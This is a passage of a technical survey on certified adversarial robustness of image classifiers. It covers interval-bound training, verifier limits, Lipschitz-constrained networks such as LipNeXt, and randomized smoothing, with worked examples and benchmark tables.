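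The right α depends strongly on the radius. De Palma used 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A plausible reason is that few neurons can switch on or off inside a small ball, so branch and bound can finish most proofs even if training only slightly encourages narrow intervals. In a large ball too many neurons can switch, so training has to make the intervals narrow. Kaulen and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. At 8/255, a fast incomplete verifier ranked the best networks in almost the same order as complete verification, while at 2/255 the two rankings agreed less well.

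SABR, a related method, runs IBP on a smaller box around the point that PGD finds. In the example, PGD lowers x₂ to 0.1. A box half the original size, placed at that edge of the ball, gives a lowest lead of 0, midway between the 0.1 found by the attack and the −0.1 from bounding the full ball. This isn't a valid bound for the whole ball, but that is harmless because the training loss is never used as a certificate. The verifier still checks the finished network over the full ball.

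De Palma's own addition is distillation. The network being trained learns to imitate the internal features of an attack-trained "teacher" network, while a blended loss keeps it verifiable. At 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one point and left certified accuracy essentially unchanged.

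### How much current networks can certify

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The benchmark's creator ran α,β-CROWN on each network for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results below. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, and CNN-7 is the seven-layer design that most work in this area uses.

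| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

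If every check that timed out would have ended in a proof, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images at 2/255, so a faster verifier could raise its score considerably. At 8/255, the same assumption gives the standard network at most 36.8%. Better verifiers can add almost nothing there, because the network misclassifies most of the other images or has a known adversarial example for them.

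On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues did better by tuning all the training settings together, reaching 30.67% certified and 39.75% clean accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images, De Palma reached 13.96% certified and 28.17% clean accuracy, again at only 1/255.

At 8/255, certified training of ReLU networks has barely progressed for years. An IBP network from 2021 had 34.97% certified accuracy, against 35.49% in the table, and the main improvement since then has been a few points of clean accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned IBP, it reached 35.35%, about the same as the much newer MTL-IBP. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

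Even these numbers are probably too high. Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main experiments for comparison. When they chose the settings on separate images, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was worse in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. The individual certificates remain valid, but the share of new images that would receive one is likely to be lower.

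The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, more than twice the certified figure. Requiring a proof accounts for only a small part of that difference. De Palma's two networks shared an architecture, and under the same attacks the attack-trained one scored 41.62% and the certifiable one 36.80%. The rest of the gap to 75.28% must come from other differences in architecture and training. Making the certifiable network wider did not help at this radius, as the table shows.

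SortNet, whose architecture limits how much any change in the input can grow, has the highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is 56.94%, well behind the ReLU networks. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. Several theorems limit what can be proved about ReLU networks with bounds that take little compute, but it is less clear that they explain the plateau.

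### The convex relaxation barrier

Many fast verifiers replace each neuron's exact behaviour with a convex set that contains it. If a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, the smallest such set is a triangle in which the output is at least 0, at least the input, and at most the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the input's range. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and IBP, can never give a better bound than these triangles. The same limit applies to methods that use the dual problem, whose solutions give lower bounds on the original minimum.

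The one-input network in the previous section had already reached this limit. Tuning the slope proved only that the lead was at least −0.5, although its true minimum was 0.5. The triangles allow a = 0 and b = 0.5 at x = 0, which makes the lead, 1.5 + 3a − 4b, equal to −0.5. No choice of slope could have improved this bound, so the verifier had to branch.

Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by computing the best triangle bound for networks trained in various ways on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The result was only slightly better than a bound that needs much less computation. The smallest change with which PGD fooled a network was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change that the bounds could prove harmless. PGD may have missed smaller attacks, which would explain part of the gap, but after this experiment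 it seemed unlikely that faster or cleverer use of the triangles would close it.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately, as a function of the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also relaxes one neuron at a time, but as a function of its individual inputs, and its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier. Other verifiers relax several neurons together. The survey by Li and colleagues ranks these as the tightest incomplete methods, but when it appeared they scaled only to networks for CIFAR-10, while interval methods also scaled to networks for TinyImageNet.

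A small example shows how relaxing neurons together can help. Let x range from −1 to 1, with u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x), and let the lead be 0.25 + u − v − x. Since u − v always equals x, the lead is always 0.25. Relaxing each neuron with its own triangle allows u = 0 and v = 0.5 at x = 0, which makes the lead −0.25, so the proof fails. A joint relaxation of the two neurons includes the equation u − v = x, so the proof succeeds.

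Joint relaxations also have a limit, because they are still convex. Suppose a second layer computes s = ReLU(u − v) and t = ReLU(v − u), and the lead is 0.5 + s + t − u − v. Both s + t and u + v equal |x|, so the lead is always 0.5. The possible pairs (u, v) form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex set that contains both segments also contains (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of their far ends. At that point s and t are zero, so the relaxation allows a lead of −0.5.

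A method that relaxes both layers together would solve this case. But adding enough layers that only copy u and v makes the example unsolvable for any method that handles a fixed number of neighbouring layers at once. Branching on whether x is positive solves the example immediately.

### What interval bounds can and cannot express

These examples concern networks that the defender did not choose. A defender who trains the network can avoid awkward cancellations, so a more important question is whether every robust classifier can be written as some network that can be verified with bounds that are quick to compute. For IBP, some theorems appear to show that this is possible, and others that it is not.

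The negative answer holds even for three points on a line. Suppose the points are at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in the positive class and the outer two in the negative class. A perfectly robust classifier is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so each point is safe up to a radius of 1, where the regions touch. One such classifier is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no ReLU network of any shape lets IBP certify every closed interval inside regions like these. The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), derives the limit from a more general theorem that IBP cannot be precise everywhere on a non-invertible function. A classifier for the three points has to rise and then fall, so it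 takes some values twice and cannot be invertible.

Mirman and colleagues recount an earlier, positive result. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a version of the universal approximation theorem for networks that IBP can analyse. For any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network for which IBP computes, on every box, a range within that tolerance of the function's true range. The theorem covers the function 1 − |x|, which classifies the three points perfectly.

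The two theorems differ in whether the network may depend on the tolerance. Consider the family of networks

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − t) − k·ReLU(−x − t), with k = 1/(1 − t),

for t from 0 up to but not including 1. Each is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. At most one of the two ReLUs can be above zero for a given x, but on an interval from −r to r with r above t, IBP lets both reach r − t at once. Its lower bound for f is therefore 1 − 2k(r − t), which is positive only if r is less than (1 + t)/2.

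| t | k | IBP certifies the middle point at any radius below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

IBP certifies the two outer points at any radius below 1, whatever t is. So for every radius below 1, there is a network in the family for which IBP certifies all three points, as the approximation theorem suggests, but no single network works for every such radius, as the impossibility theorem implies. The closer the radius is to 1, the larger the weights must be.

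Mirman and colleagues also proved a limit for networks with one hidden layer that holds even when there are gaps between the regions. If 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up) are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, IBP cannot certify a radius of α around every point for any such network. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough, although neighbouring regions are 1 apart. The limit does not extend to deeper networks, because an approximation theorem holds with two hidden layers.

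Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they offer them as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem applies only where regions with different labels touch, and the one-layer theorem doesn't apply to CNN-7. Unless the balls around differently labelled photographs nearly touch, neither theorem rules out certified accuracy far above 35% at 8/255.

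The approximation theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that the network is small enough to use or that training will find it. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training* proves that IBP training converges with high probability under its assumptions, but a network that fits its training images may still fail on new ones.

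## How much does limiting a network's sensitivity guarantee?

A verifier that uses interval bounds has to recompute them for every input. A defender can instead set one limit for the whole network on how fast its scores can change. Certifying a new input then takes one ordinary run of the network and a division.

### From a lead to a radius

If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, moving its input by a distance d moves its vector of class scores by at most L·d. So if an attack changes the true class's score by a and a rival's by b, a² + b² is at most (L·d)². The true class's lead over that rival shrinks most when its score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount, L·d/√2 each, which reduces the lead by √2·L·d. If the true class leads its closest rival by m, no input change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the prediction.

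Suppose L = 1 and a photograph scores 1.20 for "cat", 0.70 for "dog" and 0.10 for "ship". "Cat" leads by 0.50, so the certified radius is 0.50/√2, or about 0.354. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reduce the lead by at most 0.283, which leaves "cat" ahead. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), with colour values between 0 and 1. This photograph has a certificate at 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255.

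A large lead guarantees little if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard in general, but multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a quick upper bound. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it contributes a factor of 1.

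The product of the layers' sensitivities can greatly overestimate the network's sensitivity. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the second layer adds the two outputs, which can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x, because the two ReLUs are never both active. Chaining twenty of these blocks still computes |x|, but the product grows to 2²⁰, about a million.

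For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) gives a product of 36 million. At that value, a lead of 10 would certify a radius of 0.0000002. A more careful method lowered the estimate only to about 5.5 million. For ResNet18, a later classifier, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an upper bound tens of orders of magnitude above the highest sensitivity measured on real images and mixtures of them.

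### Layers that cannot stretch a change

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a much tighter bound if the layers preserve distances. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, however deep it is.

An ordinary training step would make the weights non-orthogonal. A penalty on non-orthogonal weights keeps them close to orthogonal but gives no strict bound, so most designers build orthogonality into the layer. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), Lai, Huang and colleagues let training adjust a matrix V freely and use W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ as the layer's weights. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which is a mirror reflection. Any other V with independent columns also gives an orthogonal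 W.

Convolutions, which slide a small filter of weights across the image, are harder to handle because an orthogonal filter doesn't make the whole operation orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore apply their formula after a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency.

ReLU causes a different problem. It turns negative numbers into zero, which can erase a change. Many 1-Lipschitz networks (those with L = 1) instead use MaxMin, which sorts the numbers within each pair. For example, it turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), which has the same size.

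These layers make certificates valid, but they don't make them large. One way to get larger leads is to subtract √2·ε from the true class's score before computing the loss during training, where ε is the target radius. With ε = 36/255, the photograph's lead of 0.50 would count as 0.30. Lai and colleagues found that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to widen every lead at once, so their loss puts less weight on images whose lead is already large.

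### Why this works better for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞

Rotations preserve ordinary (ℓ2) length but can change the size of the largest coordinate, which is what ℓ∞ measures. For example, rotating (0.1, 0.1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 0.141), which raises its ℓ∞ length from 0.1 to 0.141. The only square matrices that preserve every ℓ∞ distance are those that just reorder coordinates and flip their signs, which leaves almost nothing to train.

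A designer can make a layer 1-Lipschitz for ℓ∞ by requiring that the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that this is very restrictive. Consider a classifier that must distinguish an input of d zeros from inputs with a single 1. These points are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a radius of 1/2 is possible. But each neuron's total weight of at most 1 is divided among d inputs, so at least one input has a weight of 1/d or less, and changing that input from 0 to 1 changes the neuron's sum by at most 1/d. Later layers cannot make up for this, because their weights have the same limit. If the activations act on one number at a time, no such network of any size can certify a radius above 1/(2d) for all these points. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, that is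 about 1/24 of a brightness step.

Taking a maximum avoids the limit, since the largest of the d inputs jumps from 0 to 1. SortNet comes from the same paper and led De Palma's comparison at 8/255. Each SortNet neuron sorts its shifted inputs before weighting them, so it can output the largest one.

### LipNeXt

Making earlier ℓ2 networks bigger did not reliably help. On TinyImageNet, a network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at radius 36/255, while a different design with 39 million certified 24.7%. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a design that kept improving as it grew to 2 billion parameters.

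LipNeXt represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. Each of its blocks works as follows:

1. It adds a learned number at every position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at each position.
3. A quarter of the mixed channels move by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The transpose of R then undoes the mixing.
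4. A second orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again. The block adds constants and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

None of these steps can increase a distance. After the last block, the network takes the square root of the sum of each channel's squared values over all positions, which can't increase a distance either.

The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and may flip its sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Standard attention, which transformers use to combine positions, has no finite Lipschitz constant. *LipShiFT* (2025) had already replaced it with shifts in a smaller network.

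LipNeXt also changes how the network is trained. Earlier designs rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every step, whereas LipNeXt keeps the matrix and rotates it slightly. An exact rotation needs a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but for small rotations the first few terms of its series are enough. With three terms, a rotation of 0.01 radians stretches lengths by about one part in a billion. Because these errors accumulate, the method resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network with 86 million.

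The table compares the two designs. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, and "extra images" are training images that an image generator produced.

| Data | Network | Extra images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
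| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | no | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256M | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512M | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet, 75M | no | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
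| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt, 256M | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | not given | not given |

Part of LipNeXt's gain over BRONet comes from its size. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters, slightly fewer than BRONet, reached a certified accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.0% on TinyImageNet at a radius of 36/255, so the design itself added 0.6 and 3.0 points. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters beat BRONet by 3.6 points, but training on 2 million generated images had already raised BRONet's score by nearly as much.

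The improvement at larger radii is more impressive. Hu and colleagues trained a separate 2-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for the earlier LiResNet, which had 51 million parameters. On a 400-class subset, doubling the width of LipNeXt twice raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%. Each doubling quadruples the number of parameters, so each gain of 3 to 4 points required a network four times as large.

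### More images or more parameters?

On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset and added generated images to counter it.

Prach and Lampert (2024) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the amount of training data is the main limit on certified accuracy. Their 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take sixteen times as much data.

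That explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved through network size alone. A theorem called the law of robustness also links smoothness to the number of parameters. The amount of data and the size of the network probably both matter, and which one limits a network depends on the dataset.

*LipSSD* (2026) later extended the same layers beyond classification, replacing every convolutional block with an orthogonal one in a network that locates objects in a picture.

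### How certain and how cheap is the guarantee?

Randomized smoothing, the main alternative for ℓ2, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Hu and colleagues note that its certificates typically have a false-positive rate of up to 0.1%, and that each requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. Most published tests of smoothing therefore use at most 1,000 images. A Lipschitz certificate takes a single run and has no sampling error. The difference in computation matters more, because a user of smoothing can lower the error rate by taking more samples. Smoothing, however, works with any classifier, while a Lipschitz network needs its own architecture and training.

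Calling the guarantee deterministic also assumes that the value of L is correct. A common method estimates the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) instead computed sound upper bounds with a program they proved correct. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, they also exploited flaws in an earlier certifier, which certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a radius of 1.58 for a network that had many adversarial examples within that distance.

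Rounding errors can also make these certificates false. Murray (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, 2026) searched for false certificates from the verified program. On three ordinary networks, he found none for unmodified test images at the usual radii. After tampering with the weights to magnify rounding errors, he used attacks to show that 370 certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9%, were false. His method adds a proven allowance for rounding and still takes only milliseconds per input.

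Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it doesn't cover LipNeXt, which trains with 16-bit numbers. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that such low precision makes L depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process. A certificate needs a proven limit on this error, even though the effect may be small. If each of 32 blocks stretched distances by 0.1%, for example, L would be about 1.03 and every true radius about 3% smaller.

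### What the eye would see

Within a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 values by one step each. Nobody would notice if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changed by one step, but that change has a length of 0.217, which exceeds the radius. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds even a radius of 1.

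The same radius gives a weaker guarantee for larger images. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a radius of 36/255 covers a one-step change to fewer than 1% of them. Covering a one-step change to all of them would require a radius of 1.52.

Small ℓ2 changes therefore meet some of the conditions for a settled threat. Certificates take little compute, and sound methods exist, although researchers have yet to apply them to the largest networks. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 93.6% of the most robust attack-trained model in Bunzel's comparison. The main obstacle is the radius. On CIFAR-10, the smallest standard radius that covers a one-step change to every value is 72/255, where certified accuracy drops to 68.6%. On ImageNet, even a radius of 1 doesn't cover such a change, and LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at that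 radius.

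## What does randomized smoothing guarantee?

Randomized smoothing also limits a classifier's sensitivity, but without special layers or any knowledge of the classifier's internals. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier g adds an independent bell-curve (Gaussian) random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and returns the class that f picks most often on such noisy copies. Let pA be the probability that f picks the winning class and pB the probability that it picks the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

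R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f picks "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for the other 10%. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The certificate covers only g, so f may still have adversarial examples right next to x.

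### Why the theorem holds

An attack δ moves the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies is then centred on x + δ, but it overlaps the old cloud, which limits how much the vote can change. To find this limit, the proof uses the classifier whose vote changes most.

1. Suppose f labels at least 90% of the old cloud "cat", and nothing else is known about it. The worst such classifier labels as little of the new cloud "cat" as possible.
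2. At each point, compare the density of the new cloud with that of the old one. Points where this ratio is low contribute a lot to the required 90% and little to the new vote. The worst classifier therefore labels points "cat" in order of increasing ratio, up to some cut-off t where it reaches 90%.
3. No other classifier can do worse. To differ, it must drop some points below the cut-off and add others above it, and the added points must weigh at least as much as the dropped ones in the old cloud. Moving to the new cloud multiplies the added weight by more than t and the dropped weight by at most t, so the "cat" vote cannot end up lower. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.
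4. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attack. The points below the cut-off therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
5. The half-space contains 90% of the old cloud, so its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from x. An attack of length d brings the centre of the cloud that much closer to the boundary, and the "cat" vote drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ). For d = 0.4 this is about 68%, and it reaches 50% at d = 0.64.

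With more than two classes, a rival's vote can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ), by the same argument. The two limits are equal when d = R.

The half-space also shows that no larger radius can be proved from f's vote shares alone. It is a possible base classifier with exactly these votes, and its smoothed label changes just beyond R. The linear cat-or-dog classifier from the first section is a half-space of this kind. Smoothing leaves all its answers unchanged, and with exact probabilities the formula gives the photograph's full distance from the boundary, about 1.62, for any σ. A smoothed neural network, however, may be robust well beyond R.

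Before Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and others proved a guarantee for this method using inequalities from differential privacy, a field in which researchers add noise to computations so that changing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of the results. They also trained the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Li and others then obtained a larger radius with information theory, but both radii are smaller than R. Cullen and colleagues rate the worst-case approach as the best performing of the three.

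A later result connects smoothing to Lipschitz networks. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the candidate's votes. Reusing the first copies would bias the estimate, because the candidate won partly by luck.
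3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for pA. The chance that the true value is below this bound is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound p is above one half, return the candidate with radius σΦ⁻¹(p), which assumes that all other votes go to a single rival. Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.5 and 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound on the top class's probability is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 that a probability of exactly 0.9 would give. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound is 0.867 and the radius is 0.56.

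Sampling reduces the radius far more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which gives the largest radius provable from n samples.

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

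These limits apply even to a classifier that always returns "cat", whose true radius is infinite. After n unanimous votes, we can conclude only that f disagrees on less than about 6.9/n of the copies. Ten times as many samples reduce this bound tenfold, but the certified radius grows only slightly because the tail of a bell curve thins out so quickly. Doubling the certified radius from 1.23 to 2.46 would take more than 16 million samples instead of 1,000.

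Hu and colleagues consider even this 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable where guarantees must be absolute. Whether to accept it is a policy question, but reducing it is easier than they suggest. For unanimous votes, the radius depends only on ln(1/α)/n, so lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes three times as many samples for the same radius.

The larger problem is how long the basic method takes. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the sampler abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this, because even a change inside the certified radius can push the winning vote down to just above one half, where the sampler will often abstain.

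### Making the base model tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier usually recognises noisy pictures. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, far more than any radius in the table. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at this noise level gave a correct, certified answer for only 8.4% of images, even at radius 0.

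The simplest remedy is to train the network on images with noise of the same σ, which raised the figure to 63.4%. Later methods also train on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, or maximise the certified radius directly.

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. It passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that removes noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as a single base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise.

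Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues explain how this works in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). A diffusion model learns from images of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a shrinks from near 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The defender picks the stage at which √((1 − a)/a) equals σ, multiplies the noisy copy by √a, and has the model estimate the noise. Subtracting this estimate gives a clean image in one step. Image generators normally remove noise over many steps, but here that would take longer and let errors build up. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adds that the extra steps introduce their own randomness, which makes the votes more variable.

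One-step denoising leaves an error of σ times the difference between the true and the estimated noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised images differed more from the originals as σ grew, so the classifier received images unlike its training data. They therefore searched for the noise that, after denoising, most degraded the classifier's predictions, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report record certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

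### How much smoothing can certify

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 test pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3, choosing the best σ for each radius. Carlini and colleagues raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71% with their diffusion denoiser. LipNeXt, by comparison, certifies only 22.4% at radius 1. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by one step produces a change of length 1.52, so Cohen and colleagues' 2019 classifier was already certified against such a change for at least 19% of pictures.

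The table shows recent measurements, all at σ = 0.5. The first four rows come from Lin and colleagues, and the last comes from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). An ensemble averages several networks.

| Data | Base classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained network | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | not given | 21.8% |
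| CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained ensemble | 68.8% | 60.1% | 48.4% | not given | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | Noise-trained network | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | not given | 34.6% |
| ImageNet | Noise-trained ensemble | 61.2% | 56.5% | 50.1% | not given | 39.6% |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoiser and large transformer | 59.4% | 55.2% | 51.6% | 48.2% | not given |

The figure in the last row is well below the 71% that Carlini reached with a similar design. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 68% of pictures at radius 0.5, so many of their predictions were stable but wrong.

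LipNeXt does better than these smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 68.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.28, although the smoothed classifiers would do better at small radii with a lower σ. Raising σ allows larger certified radii but makes f err more often, so no single value is best for every image.

Choosing σ separately for each input is risky because an attacker who changes the input may also change σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. Their method ensures this with a second smoothed classifier, which picks σ from a short list and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two failure probabilities add up. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. In relative terms, it certified 20.0% more CIFAR-10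 images at radius 0.75 and 17.1% more ImageNet images at radius 1 than earlier ways of adapting σ.

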